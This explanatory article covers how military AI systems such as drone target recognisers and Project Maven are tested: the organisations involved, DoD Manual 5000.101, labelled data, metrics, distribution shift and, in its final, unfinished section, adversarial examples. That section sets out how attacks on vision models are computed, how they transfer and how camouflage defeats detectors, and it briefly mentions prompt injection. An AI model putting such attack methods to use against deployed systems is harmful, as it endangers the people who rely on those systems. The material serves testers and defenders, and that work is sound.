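# Testing and evaluation of safety-critical military AI systems

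## What military testers must show, and how testing is organised

Testing means gathering evidence about how a system behaves, and evaluation means judging that evidence against stated criteria. Armed forces have tested and evaluated aircraft, missiles and radios for generations, and must now also do so with software that learned its behaviour from data. Some of that software is safety-critical, meaning its errors can kill or injure people.

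Target recognition is the clearest case. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the US Congress's audit office, Project Maven detects and identifies objects in imagery and video so that military commands can locate them in near real time. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) set up Maven in 2017. By February 2026, the department had counted 378 uses of AI across its organisations.

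Autonomous vehicles can do harm just by moving. On 19 November 2026, Near Earth Autonomy flew a converted Black Hawk helicopter in Tennessee while operators supervised from ground stations. The helicopter avoided obstacles, followed the terrain 300 feet above the ground and checked unprepared landing sites for slopes and hazards. This is the company's own account, published in Soldier Systems' *Near Earth Autonomy Demonstrates Hazard Avoidance and Adaptive Mission Execution* (2026).

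Decision-support software does not fire or move anything itself, so the danger is that a commander will act on a wrong picture of the situation. One example is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and battlefield information for commanders. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as the Pentagon's flagship decision-support software.

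Autonomy means that people have delegated a task to a machine, and AI is one way to build a machine that can do it. Near Earth describes the helicopter's pilot software as deterministic (the same inputs always give the same outputs), so a tester would first want to know which parts of the aircraft, if any, learned from data. Contractors do not always make this clear. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends contracts that require developers to disclose it, so that testers and users do not end up with "hidden AI".

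Suppose an army buys an armed drone. Trained software, called a model, draws a box round each vehicle in the camera's view and labels it "tank" or "civilian vehicle", with a score for the strength of the match. The drone steers itself to keep a boxed tank in view, while a crew on the ground watches the feed and decides whether to fire. Before the army uses the drone in a war, testers must show that it finds tanks often enough, mislabels civilian vehicles rarely enough and flies safely, and that its crew can tell when it has gone wrong.

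### Why learned behaviour is harder to test

If a programmer wrote the drone's recognition logic by hand, a tester could read and check each rule, such as tracks instead of wheels, a turret, or a long barrel. The tester could also trace a wrong label back to the line of code that produced it. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), such logic poses no new problem for testers, even when people call it AI. The guidebook treats expert systems and conventional grammar checkers as "just software" that can be tested with standard methods.

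Machine-learning models are difficult to test. Developers train a model by giving it many examples and correcting its wrong outputs, which sets the numbers called its parameters. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and they generally don't correspond in any straightforward way to features such as a tank's turret or barrel. Developers also rely on the examples instead of writing down what separates every tank from every lorry, so the tester has no readable specification to check the model against and has to judge it largely by its outputs. In the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a committee advising the US Air Force contrasted a route-planning algorithm, which engineers can prove correct without much difficulty, with a neural network for target detection that might sit in the same aircraft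 but has a very different structure and different vulnerabilities.

A trained model's behaviour depends on the examples it learned from. If every tank in the training pictures stood on sand and every lorry on tarmac, the model may have learned to separate sand from tarmac, and a good score on similar pictures would not reveal the mistake. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Pentagon's rulebook for operational tests of AI, instructs testers to allow for the fact that several training runs on the same data can produce different models. Test results for one of these models may therefore not apply to another.

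Nobody can fly an aircraft at every height and speed, so testers choose a set of points and estimate the behaviour in between. This works if behaviour changes smoothly, which learned models often fail to do. With aircraft, testers can usually predict from physics where behaviour will change abruptly, such as near Mach 1, and test those conditions more closely. For most machine learning, no theory predicts where such changes will occur, as the Department of Defense's guidebook points out. A very small change in the input can flip the output, a property known as brittleness, and failures may be scattered among conditions that look ordinary. Even if the drone labels tanks correctly from 1,000 and 2,000 metres, testers cannot assume it will do so from 1,500.

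According to the guidebook, testers need separate figures for average and worst-case performance, and to find the worst case they need to look for failures between the points of a normal test plan. It adds that they may be unable to repeat a failure, because no two flights give the model exactly the same pixels.

Even a well-tested model does not stay the same for long. Developers retrain it on new data, and each retraining can alter behaviour that nobody meant to touch. Some systems go on learning in use, so that their performance drifts away from whatever the testers measured. How badly this disturbs testing depends on the pace of change, and the Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), from the Pentagon's panel of outside science advisers, compares three cases:

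- A target recogniser for major combat vehicles needs few updates, because the vehicles and the sensors change slowly. Human testers can check each version, and the Board judged present processes "generally adequate".
- Systems for defeating roadside bombs had to change within days or hours, since the bomb-makers kept adapting. Automated tests have to do most of the work there, and a tester reviews the overall results.
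- In electronic warfare, opposing systems may adapt to each other in real time, too fast for any human check. Developers have to set limits on the inputs and outputs, and test those limits before use.

The notional drone falls in the first case, and the Board's verdict on it may be too optimistic. An enemy crew can weld a cage over a turret in an afternoon, changing how the vehicle looks. A new camera on the drone alters every picture that reaches the model, and the Board warned that changes in the sensing system can affect performance. The developmental testing guidebook gives a more pessimistic assessment of machine learning in general, describing traditional comprehensive testing as "no longer feasible" for many AI components.

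### Levels of test and kinds of failure

The guidebook separates the testing of components, subsystems, full systems and missions. For the drone, three levels are enough: the model alone, the integrated system, and the mission with its crew.

| Level | What testers put in | What they measure | What they cannot yet see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Labelled pictures of vehicles | Tanks found; civilian vehicles wrongly labelled "tank" | Effects of the real camera, processor and flight controls |
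| Integrated system | The complete drone, in simulation or over a test range | Labels in flight, flight path, response to commands | How a crew under pressure uses the labels |
| Mission with its crew | Drone, typical crew, a realistic task and an opposing force | Right vehicles struck or spared; errors that the crew caught | Rare events, because such trials are few and expensive |

A good result at one level does not guarantee a good result at the next. Engineers may develop the model on a large computer and then compress it to fit the small processor on board, so that the deployed model differs slightly from the one they tested. The Department of Defense's manual has testers consider this effect. CNAS notes more broadly that technical measures of a module may not correlate directly with performance in operations. The drone could label 98 per cent of test pictures correctly and still be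 useless if the labels reach the crew's screen five seconds late.

The National Academies committee divided military AI into three levels by how closely people work with it. An element, such as a ground-avoidance function, is part of a larger system, and the user can do little except accept or reject its output. An independent system combines several elements behind a fixed interface; the committee's example was Project Maven. In a joint cognitive system, such as a pilot and an aircraft, neither the human nor the machine can do the job alone, and authority passes back and forth between them. This third level is the hardest to test because it can fail through subtle mismatches between human and machine, which testers find difficult to anticipate or simulate. Adding a chatbot to the interface can make this worse, because users may expect it to understand as a partner would, when it has no understanding.

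The drone can fail in four ways. It misses a target when the model labels a tank as a civilian vehicle or does not box it at all, and the surviving tank may fire on friendly troops. It reports a false target when the model labels a bus or lorry as a tank. Engineers choose the score above which the drone reports a tank, and lowering it reduces missed targets but increases false ones. Testers cannot pick the right setting from the data alone, because someone with command responsibility has to decide how many missed tanks are as bad as one false target.

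The third kind is unsafe motion, where the drone turns to keep a tank in view and flies into a hillside or another aircraft. Testing the model one picture at a time cannot find this fault, because it lies between the model's label and the drone's controls.

The fourth kind is a misled operator, which can occur even when every label is correct. The crew may read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the vehicle is a tank, although nobody has checked that the scores behave like probabilities. They may also stop looking closely after a week without errors. Under the Department of Defense's manual, operational testers evaluate whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves its expected limits, and whether they recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. The Defense Science Board describes troops who rely on a system they do not believe in because they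 have no alternative, and troops who believe in a system but will not use it without controls. The Board would address both problems mainly through training, which seems optimistic for the first group because their doubts may be correct.

### From a requirement to an assurance case

No test result holds in all conditions, so testers have to state where theirs applies. The operational design domain is the set of conditions (terrain, weather, sensors, targets, enemy action) in which a system has to work. For the drone it might be daylight, open country, heights from 1,000 to 3,000 metres, a named list of vehicle types, and no smoke. Reliability is the probability that a system performs its task without failure under stated conditions, so it is undefined without them. Engineers often measure hardware reliability as the average time between failures, but software does not wear out, and learned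 models make errors that are unpredictable in timing and size. The Department of Defense's guidebook concludes that machine learning will need new measures of reliability, and that testers will have to give decision makers more information than usual.

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. For example, a drone's specification might require its model to detect 95 per cent of the tanks in a set of test pictures. If the model detects 96 per cent, the drone passes verification on that point. It still fails validation if the crew finds that it draws boxes around tanks only after they have driven under trees.

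In US practice, verification corresponds roughly to developmental testing, and validation to operational testing. Developmental tests are run while the system is being developed, to find faults and check technical requirements. US law defines an operational test as a field test "under realistic operational conditions" to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for combat use "by typical military users". According to the Defense Science Board, a system can pass developmental tests and later perform poorly because officials fix the requirements early, sometimes years before the final operational test, and the enemy has changed in the meantime. The drone, for example, might meet every requirement for recognising the tanks of five years ago but fail to recognise current ones.

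An assurance case brings the test results together as claims, evidence, and an argument that links the evidence to the claims. For the drone, one claim might be that it labels fewer than one civilian vehicle in a thousand as a tank inside its operational design domain. The evidence would include scores on labelled pictures and records of flight trials. Testers must then argue that the pictures resemble the place where the drone will fly, that the trial crews resemble real crews, and that no later update has made the results obsolete. This argument is often the weakest part, because testers can produce more evidence by running more tests, but they have to use judgement to decide how closely the tests resemble war.

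The National Academies committee adopted this view of testing, quoting the defence analyst David Tate's definition, in which testing produces "the evidence that completes the needed assurance arguments". It did not set a universal threshold for sufficient confidence. In its view, how much confidence is enough depends on urgency, risk and the operator's needs, and users will in any case compare a new AI system with whatever they had before. For the drone, the comparison is with a human crew searching the same video unaided, who also miss tanks and misidentify lorries. Commanders can make that comparison only if the test programme also measures the unaided crew's performance.

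### Who does the testing in the Pentagon

The most detailed published rules are American, and classified practice may differ. The US military services run most of the tests. Their test centres handle developmental testing, and each service has an independent organisation for operational testing. Central offices in the Pentagon write the rules and supervise.

The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing, and the Under Secretary's staff wrote the February 2025 guidebook for government test teams. The guidebook urges these teams to get involved while a model is still in development, because developers refine models continuously and a test at the end would come too late to shape the design.

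The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational testing. It dates from 1983 and reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. It issues policy, monitors the services' operational tests and independently assesses whether a new system is ready for production and for troops. It also oversees live-fire testing, which examines how lethal a system is and how well it survives attack. For AI, live-fire tests must include attacks on the data and the model. In 2023 about 270 programmes were on the list that the office shares with the developmental testing side, according to the Defense Science Board. The office has since lost staff, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026).

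The third body is the Pentagon's AI office, until recently the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Under the Department of Defense's manual, it issues guidance and methods for testing AI and coordinates common tools with the other two bodies, which keep their role in overseeing tests. It also promotes the use of AI and supports programmes such as the Maven Smart System, so it has a stake in the results. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) traces the move to a White House plan to drive the adoption of AI. One official now oversees both the office that promotes AI in the armed forces and the staff who supervise its developmental tests. The operational test office is outside that chain of command, which makes its independence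 more important than before.

On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). The new name follows a presidential order of September 2026 that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" for AI, and it marks no change in the technology or the law. Vincent found that the office's website now lists only its head and his deputy, and that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven Smart System. Outsiders would therefore struggle to find out who is responsible for the system's test evidence.

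### What DoD Manual 5000.101 covers

The operational test office issued DoD Manual 5000.101 on 9 December 2024. It governs operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, however the Pentagon buys them, including those in highly secret special access programmes. It requires tests of the model integrated with the rest of the system and its human operators, allows for tests of the model alone, and sets rules for the data that testers keep from developers. For autonomous weapons, it applies alongside DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, which separately requires realistic developmental and operational tests.

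The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples that carry the right answer, such as pictures labelled "tank". It describes this as the most mature area for its procedures. The manual does not apply to "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to raise a score, and there is no known correct answer to check each action against. Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and people often use it for tasks that its developers never trained it to do, so testers may not have a fixed list of tasks to test. Oddly, the manual still tells planners to allow for hallucinations, a failing of the generative models it excludes.

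The manual covers the drone's vehicle-labelling model, but it offers no procedure for testing the steering if the makers trained it by reinforcement learning, or for a language model if they added one to summarise the video for the commander. Those parts are still subject to operational testing, because the Pentagon's general test instruction, issued on the same day, applies to the system as a whole, but testers have no agreed method for them. Developmental testers are only slightly better off. Their guidebook includes checks for some faults peculiar to reinforcement learning, but leaves fuller treatment of it, and the emerging problems of testing generative AI, to later releases.

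The operational test office promised to update the manual once procedures for the excluded types had matured. In July 2026 the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed the original date and no changes. The military already uses some of the excluded types. The uses that GAO's auditors examined for their October 2026 report included agentic AI, which pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions, usually with a generative language model at its core.

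## Testing models on labelled data

Testers can check a supervised model by running it on pictures whose correct labels they already know and counting its mistakes. This is a cheap way to test the drone's vehicle recogniser, because nothing has to fly. It measures how often the model finds tanks and how often it mistakes a bus for one. The results hold only for pictures like the ones in the test, so the main difficulty is getting pictures that resemble what the drone would see in a war.

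### Preparing the data

Labelling starts with footage that covers the heights, seasons and terrain in the operational design domain. People then draw a box round each vehicle and label it. Testers treat these labels as the truth, so careless labelling makes test scores unreliable as well as harming training. Katrina Manson, who wrote a 2026 book on Project Maven, told The Wire China that the project first relied on volunteers from the military services. Their labels were inconsistent, and some volunteers wrote expletives on the images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

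Well-labelled images can still be unsuitable if they contain an accidental pattern. One American collection, which comes close to what the drone's testers need, has infrared and visible-light footage from 2006 of a pickup, an SUV, a T72 tank and other military vehicles. But the MTLB (an armoured vehicle) and the D20 (a howitzer) always appear together, often with one partly hiding the other, so a model could learn to identify the howitzer by looking for the armoured vehicle. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) leaves both out of its experiments.

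Developers also clean the data before training. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, this can include deleting outliers and filling in missing values, and testers should find out what the developers did. Deleting an apparent outlier may remove the only picture taken through smoke.

Next comes the split. Developers commonly set aside 10 to 30% of the data for testing. The Department of Defense's manual defines four datasets:

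| Dataset | Use | Can developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Sets the model's parameters | Yes |
| Validation | Tracks learning and helps developers tune the training process | Yes |
| Test | Assesses the trained model once learning is complete | Yes, shared with testers |
| Independent test | Judges performance in operational conditions | No |

Testers withhold the last set because developers tend to keep whatever changes raise the score. Even without cheating, a contractor who tries twenty versions of the model on the same 1,000 pictures and delivers the best one has partly selected for luck, and that version will probably do worse on new pictures. Reusing an independent set causes the same problem if testers return detailed results each time. The manual suggests enlarging the set over time, and a trusted agent helps the testers maintain it.

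The manual also requires that the independent set share no picture with the other three, draw on existing scenarios such as defence planning scenarios, allow for spurious inputs, and include conditions that the training data lacked. The guidebook describes a weaker method, in which developers and testers divide one pool of data and check that the parts are statistically similar. This measures how well the model handles data similar to its training data. If the pool is drone video, consecutive frames of the same lorry can end up in both the training and test sets, and the model scores well on the second frame because it trained on the first.

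When performance on the validation data stops improving, developers fix the training settings and usually train one last time on the training and validation data together. Testers then freeze the model by recording its exact version and the score above which it reports a tank. They must test again after any later change. Under the guidebook, testers also check which measure the model was trained to improve, since a model tuned for overall accuracy may miss rare targets. In *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) announced a second edition of the guidebook that will add generative AI and reinforcement learning.

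### Reading the scores

Suppose the drone's frozen model examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are tanks.

| | Model reports a tank | Model reports no tank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Civilian vehicles | 20 | 960 | 980 |
| Total | 39 | 961 | 1,000 |

Testers can calculate four figures from this table:

- Recall is the share of real tanks that the model reports: 19 of 20, or 95%.
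- The false-positive rate is the share of civilian vehicles that it reports as tanks: 20 of 980, or about 2%.
- Precision is the share of its tank reports that are right: 19 of 39, or about 49%.
- Accuracy is the share of all vehicles that it gets right: 979 of 1,000, or 97.9%.

So a model that is wrong about only one civilian vehicle in fifty still gives the crew more false tanks than real ones. Civilian vehicles outnumber tanks by 49 to one, and 2% of a large group is as many vehicles as 95% of a small one. If *p* is the share of tanks among all vehicles, then

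precision = (recall × *p*) ÷ (recall × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*)).

The same model would have 98% precision on a test set that was half tanks, but about 9% on a road where only two in 1,000 vehicles were tanks. A contractor could therefore mislead the buyer by truthfully reporting the 98%. Testers can avoid this by measuring recall and the false-positive rate, then calculating precision for the mix of vehicles they expect. To reach 90% precision in the original example without missing more tanks, developers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 2% to about 0.2%.

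Accuracy is even less useful here. A model that never reports a tank classifies 980 vehicles correctly, so its accuracy is 98.0%, higher than the drone's 97.9%. The guidebook gives a similar example of a terrorism predictor that always outputs "no attack" and is almost perfectly accurate. Developers often combine precision and recall, with equal weight, into an F1 score. The drone's F1 score is about 0.64, the same as that of a model that misses half the tanks but is right 90% of the time when it reports one, though a commander would probably not consider the two equally good.

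Labelling errors also distort test results more when targets are rare. If a test set contains 20 tanks and about 1,000 civilian vehicles, and labellers wrongly mark 1% of the civilian vehicles as tanks, about 30 vehicles will be labelled as tanks. A perfect model would find the 20 real tanks but appear to miss the other 10.

Testers then break the scores down by condition, because an average can hide poor performance in one of them. The drone that found 19 of 20 tanks might have found all 18 in open country but only one of the two under trees. Two tanks are far too few to establish a detection rate for woodland, but the miss is reason enough to collect more pictures there before anyone relies on the 95% figure.

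Calibration is the match between a model's scores and how often it is right. To measure it, testers group the model's labels by score and check how many in each group are correct. If the drone's model is well calibrated, about 90% of the vehicles it labels "tank" with a score of 0.9 are tanks. Calibration, like precision, depends on the mix of vehicles. A score that correctly meant a 98% chance of a tank on a test set of half tanks would mean a much lower chance over an ordinary road, where few vehicles are tanks.

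### When conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop and test a model and the data it receives in service. In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an example, reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental target recogniser performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and was correct about 25% of the time.

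The 90% in the headline was the model's own confidence. Simpson gave no measured accuracy for the original conditions, so the case is better evidence that the model was poorly calibrated when conditions changed than of how far its accuracy fell. Simpson blamed the training data, which is plausible. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can tell from the result which change caused the poor performance.

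Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, separated some of these causes using radar images. On MSTAR, a public dataset that covers ten military vehicle types and that researchers have used for more than 25 years, a modern network identified 99.1% of the vehicles. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground, and retrained and retested the network. It still identified 73.3% of the vehicles, compared with 10% for guessing. The training and test images shared the same ground clutter, and the network had learned to use it. Other researchers had found this flaw in MSTAR as early as 2004.

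A newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings. Shaya trained the network on two simple settings. It classified 96.8% of held-back pictures from those settings correctly, but only 22.8% of pictures from the other three, which were new to it and more cluttered. Hiding the background in both training and testing raised the score in the new settings to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors. Two training settings are very few, and a military programme with more varied data should lose less accuracy in new settings, but testing only on the familiar settings would not have revealed the drop.

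Shaya also varied how steeply the radar pointed down at the vehicles, keeping the amount of training data fixed. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. In another experiment, most vehicle types had training pictures at the test angle and a few did not. When the nearest training pictures of those few were 45 degrees away, accuracy on them was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had pictures at the test angle. The network mostly mistook them for the types it had seen from that angle. An army could easily create this problem for the drone by training it on plenty of overhead pictures of its own tanks but only ground-level photographs of the enemy's newest one.

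### Testing for distribution shift

The easiest method is to degrade the test images with software, adding blur, noise, glare or fog in increasing amounts and plotting recall against the amount. If recall falls slowly, the model can probably tolerate ordinary bad weather. If it drops sharply at some point, that point is a candidate limit for the operational design domain. These tests cover natural corruptions, and deliberate attacks on the input need separate tests. The method's main weakness is that it doesn't reproduce all the effects of real weather. Software can add snowflakes to a summer picture of a tank, for example, but the tank's tracks will still be uncovered and its engine will look as warm as before.

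A stronger test uses places and seasons that are absent from the training data. Testers hold back every picture from one valley, or from the whole winter, instead of a random tenth of the pictures from everywhere. Silva, Remer and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios*, found that this can change scores more than choosing a better model does. They used 84,835 images of vehicles in Brazil, on tasks such as judging a vehicle's orientation. *SULAND v2* (2026), which compares systems for spotting landmines from drones and ground robots, reports that their ranking changed between familiar and new conditions, and that larger models did not consistently hold up better. An army that chose a supplier by its score on familiar pictures could therefore pass over one whose system works better in new conditions.

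No programme can hold back test data for every possible combination of conditions, so testers need to know which ones their data cover. Combinatorial coverage measures this by counting the smaller combinations, such as pairs of values, that appear in the data. Suppose the drone's test conditions have three factors: weather (clear, rain, snow), camera angle (shallow, medium, steep) and sensor (colour, infrared). There are 18 full combinations and 21 pairs of values, such as "snow and infrared". Each picture covers three pairs, and nine well-chosen combinations can cover all 21. The reduction is much larger with more factors. Ten factors with three values each have 59,049 full combinations, but fewer than 20 can cover every pair. Testers still need many pictures for each combination they choose.

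*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines *t*-way coverage as the share of all valid combinations of *t* values that appear in a dataset. If the drone's data include everything except infrared pictures in snow, they cover 20 of the 21 pairs (95%) and 15 of the 18 triples (83%). A second measure compares two datasets:

set difference coverage = (combinations in the test data that are absent from the training data) ÷ (all combinations in the test data).

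A result of 0 means that the model has trained on every combination in the test, and 1 means that it has trained on none. Testers can also list the new combinations and score the model on them separately. Measures like these fit the Department of Defense's manual, which suggests judging a test by how much its data differ from the training data and whether they contain the combinations of features found in operations.

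Evidence that coverage predicts performance is mixed. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites earlier work in which a dataset with greater coverage produced a better model. But in Shaya's experiment, spreading a fixed number of pictures over more angles did not help. For tests at 45 degrees, training at 30 degrees alone gave 71.0%, while training at 15, 30 and 60 degrees gave 66.6%. Coverage measures whether a combination appears at all, regardless of how many pictures show it.

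Testers must also divide continuous factors such as height into bands, as *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) explains. If the drone's testers made a single band from 1,000 to 3,000 metres, one picture from 1,000 metres would count as covering the whole band. Testers can count only the factors they thought to list, so a table of weather, angle and sensor would not show whether the data included a tank with a cage welded over its turret.

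### Synthetic pictures

Real pictures of military targets are often scarce. Russian missile launchers, for example, are much harder to film in different kinds of weather than the pedestrians that driverless cars must detect. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) describes military datasets as often small and sensitive, with many scenes of rare events or restricted equipment. Developers therefore make synthetic pictures by rendering three-dimensional models of vehicles, or by using generative AI to create whole scenes or insert vehicles into real ones.

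These pictures let testers change one condition, keep everything else the same and look for failures, a use described in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026). With rendered missiles, the Air Force could have changed the angle first and then the sensor, and learned which change its model could not handle.

A good score on synthetic images is weak evidence of real-world performance until testers have shown that the images resemble real ones in the ways that matter to the model, which nobody knows in advance. A renderer might give every tank slightly sharper edges than its surroundings, and a network could easily use this detail even though no human would notice it. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends comparing the statistics of real and synthetic images, for example with principal component analysis, which finds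 the directions in which a dataset varies most. If the two sets vary in very different directions, the synthetic images are probably flawed. The guidebook also suggests checking whether the same features drive the model's output on both sets and watching for any gap in performance between them.

Comparing the model's performance on real and synthetic pictures is a more convincing check than comparing the pictures' statistics, because similar statistics do not guarantee similar errors. Testers can render scenes for which they already have real footage and see whether the model misses the same tanks in both. Agreement in summer fields supports using synthetic pictures of other summer fields, but is weak evidence about synthetic pictures of snow. The testers should also use a different renderer from the developers, or both sets of pictures may share the same flaw. Even then, a failure on synthetic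 pictures is more informative than a success, because testers can follow it up with a few real pictures of the same condition.

The Pentagon requires formal approval of data for each specific use, but when the guidebook came out in February 2025, there was no official guidance on how to comply. The manual allows synthetic pictures in the independent test set, provided test plans clearly identify them.

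### Maven's published accuracy

Early reports of Project Maven's accuracy differed widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong, a precision below 50%. Both figures could be true, as the drone example shows, but without the definitions and the mix of objects, nobody can be sure that they describe the same performance. Despite its low precision, Maven had some value. During one raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

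Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, puts Maven's accuracy at roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Manson described similar drops to The Wire China. Models trained on desert footage fell to 30% or lower in the green landscape of the Philippines. In Ukraine, they failed to recognise objects in snow and could not tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret.

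The 84% figure for humans needs more caution. Manson said that Maven's team struggled to measure accuracy partly because it had no human baseline. Neither account specifies which pictures the analysts were scored on, how long they had, or whether "accuracy" meant recall. The comparison also leaves out speed. The models can search far more territory than any team of analysts and pass what they find to people for checking.

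All these figures are for old versions of the models. In Ukraine, scores of 10 to 30% began to recover after the team collected new satellite images and had its suppliers retrain the models, but an army may not have time for this in the first days of a war. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect pictures of Chinese vessels, and the resulting model later recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Manson gave no new accuracy figure, but said performance was still short of what anyone would want. Some of the models rely on boats with a single camera, and a drop of sea spray on the lens can disrupt tracking.

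## Testing with adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. Fog and sea spray damage a picture at random, whereas an attacker searches for the change that does the most harm. Testers can run the same search before an enemy does. To test a drone's tank-detection model, for example, they take pictures in which the model finds every tank, compute changes to the tanks' appearance, and count how many tanks the model then misses or labels as lorries.

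### What the attacker knows, can change and wants

The result of an adversarial test means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can change and wants. In a white-box test, the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) assumes this to find the upper limit of a detector's vulnerability. The assumption is reasonable for a military drone, because an enemy who recovers a crashed one may be able to copy the model from its processor.

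In a black-box test, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or develops the attack on a substitute model. Attacks developed this way often transfer to the real model. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used one detector to compute camouflage for cars in overhead pictures, then tested it on others. The average precision of one of these, YOLOv8, fell from 95.4% to 19.3%. (Average precision combines precision and recall over all score thresholds, and 100% is perfect.) Keeping a model secret is therefore weak protection, although a real enemy would have to build the substitute without the army's training pictures.

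An attacker can change individual pixels only after breaking into the drone or its data link. Without that access, the attacker can still paint the tank, lay panels beside it or tamper with the pictures that developers train on. Ordinary cyber threats "frequently dominate" the new ones that AI brings, according to *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies report to the US Air Force. A test team that spends months altering pixels but never examines the data link has probably misjudged the threat.

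An attacker may want to hide a tank from a drone, make the drone report a bus as a tank, or make it fly badly. Testers need a separate test for each aim, because a model that rarely misses tanks may still be easy to fool into reporting false ones. Other attackers want information. The National Academies chapter describes inversion attacks, which recover training data by querying the model and could reveal which enemy vehicles an army has photographed. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.

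### Computing an attack

In training, developers adjust the parameters to reduce the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the picture to increase the loss. If *x* is the picture, *y* its correct label, *f* the model, *L* the loss and *δ* the change to the picture, the attacker's problem is to

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), while changing no pixel by more than *ε*.

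The limit *ε* is the most an attacker may change the brightness of each pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an *ε* of 0.01 is less than three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital picture, a change too small for most people to notice.

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published the simplest method in 2014. It uses the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. The attacker ignores the rate and moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

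*δ* = *ε* × sign(gradient of *L* with respect to *x*).

A simple linear model shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose the model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and reports a tank if the total is above zero. An attacker darkens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens each pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so all 10,000 together lower it by 1. An image of a tank that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, and the model no longer reports a tank.

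If the same changes had random signs, most would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundred times less. So a model can do well on pictures with random noise and still fail on pictures with computed changes of the same size.

For a linear model, one step finds the exact worst case. In a deep network the gradient changes as the picture changes, so one large step may go in a poor direction. Projected gradient descent, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues made a standard test in 2017, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient each time:

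new picture = clip(old picture + *α* × sign(gradient at the old picture)).

Here *α* is the step size, and "clip" keeps each pixel within *ε* of its original value. If *ε* is 0.01, an attacker might take forty steps of 0.001. Testers usually repeat the search from several random starting points and keep the worst result for the model.

*ARMOR* (2026), on recognising targets in radar images, defines adversarial robustness as a model's accuracy under this attack with a stated budget. The accuracy figure is meaningless unless the budget is given. Developers can improve robustness through adversarial training, which means generating attacks during training and teaching the model to label the altered images correctly. But *ARMOR* adds that this often requires a wider or deeper network, which is a problem for a drone with a small processor.

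### From pixels to printed patterns

Painting a tank cannot change every pixel in an enemy camera's image by exactly 1%, so attacks on real objects limit the area that changes rather than how much each pixel changes. They usually use a brightly patterned patch that covers part of the object, or camouflage that covers all of it.

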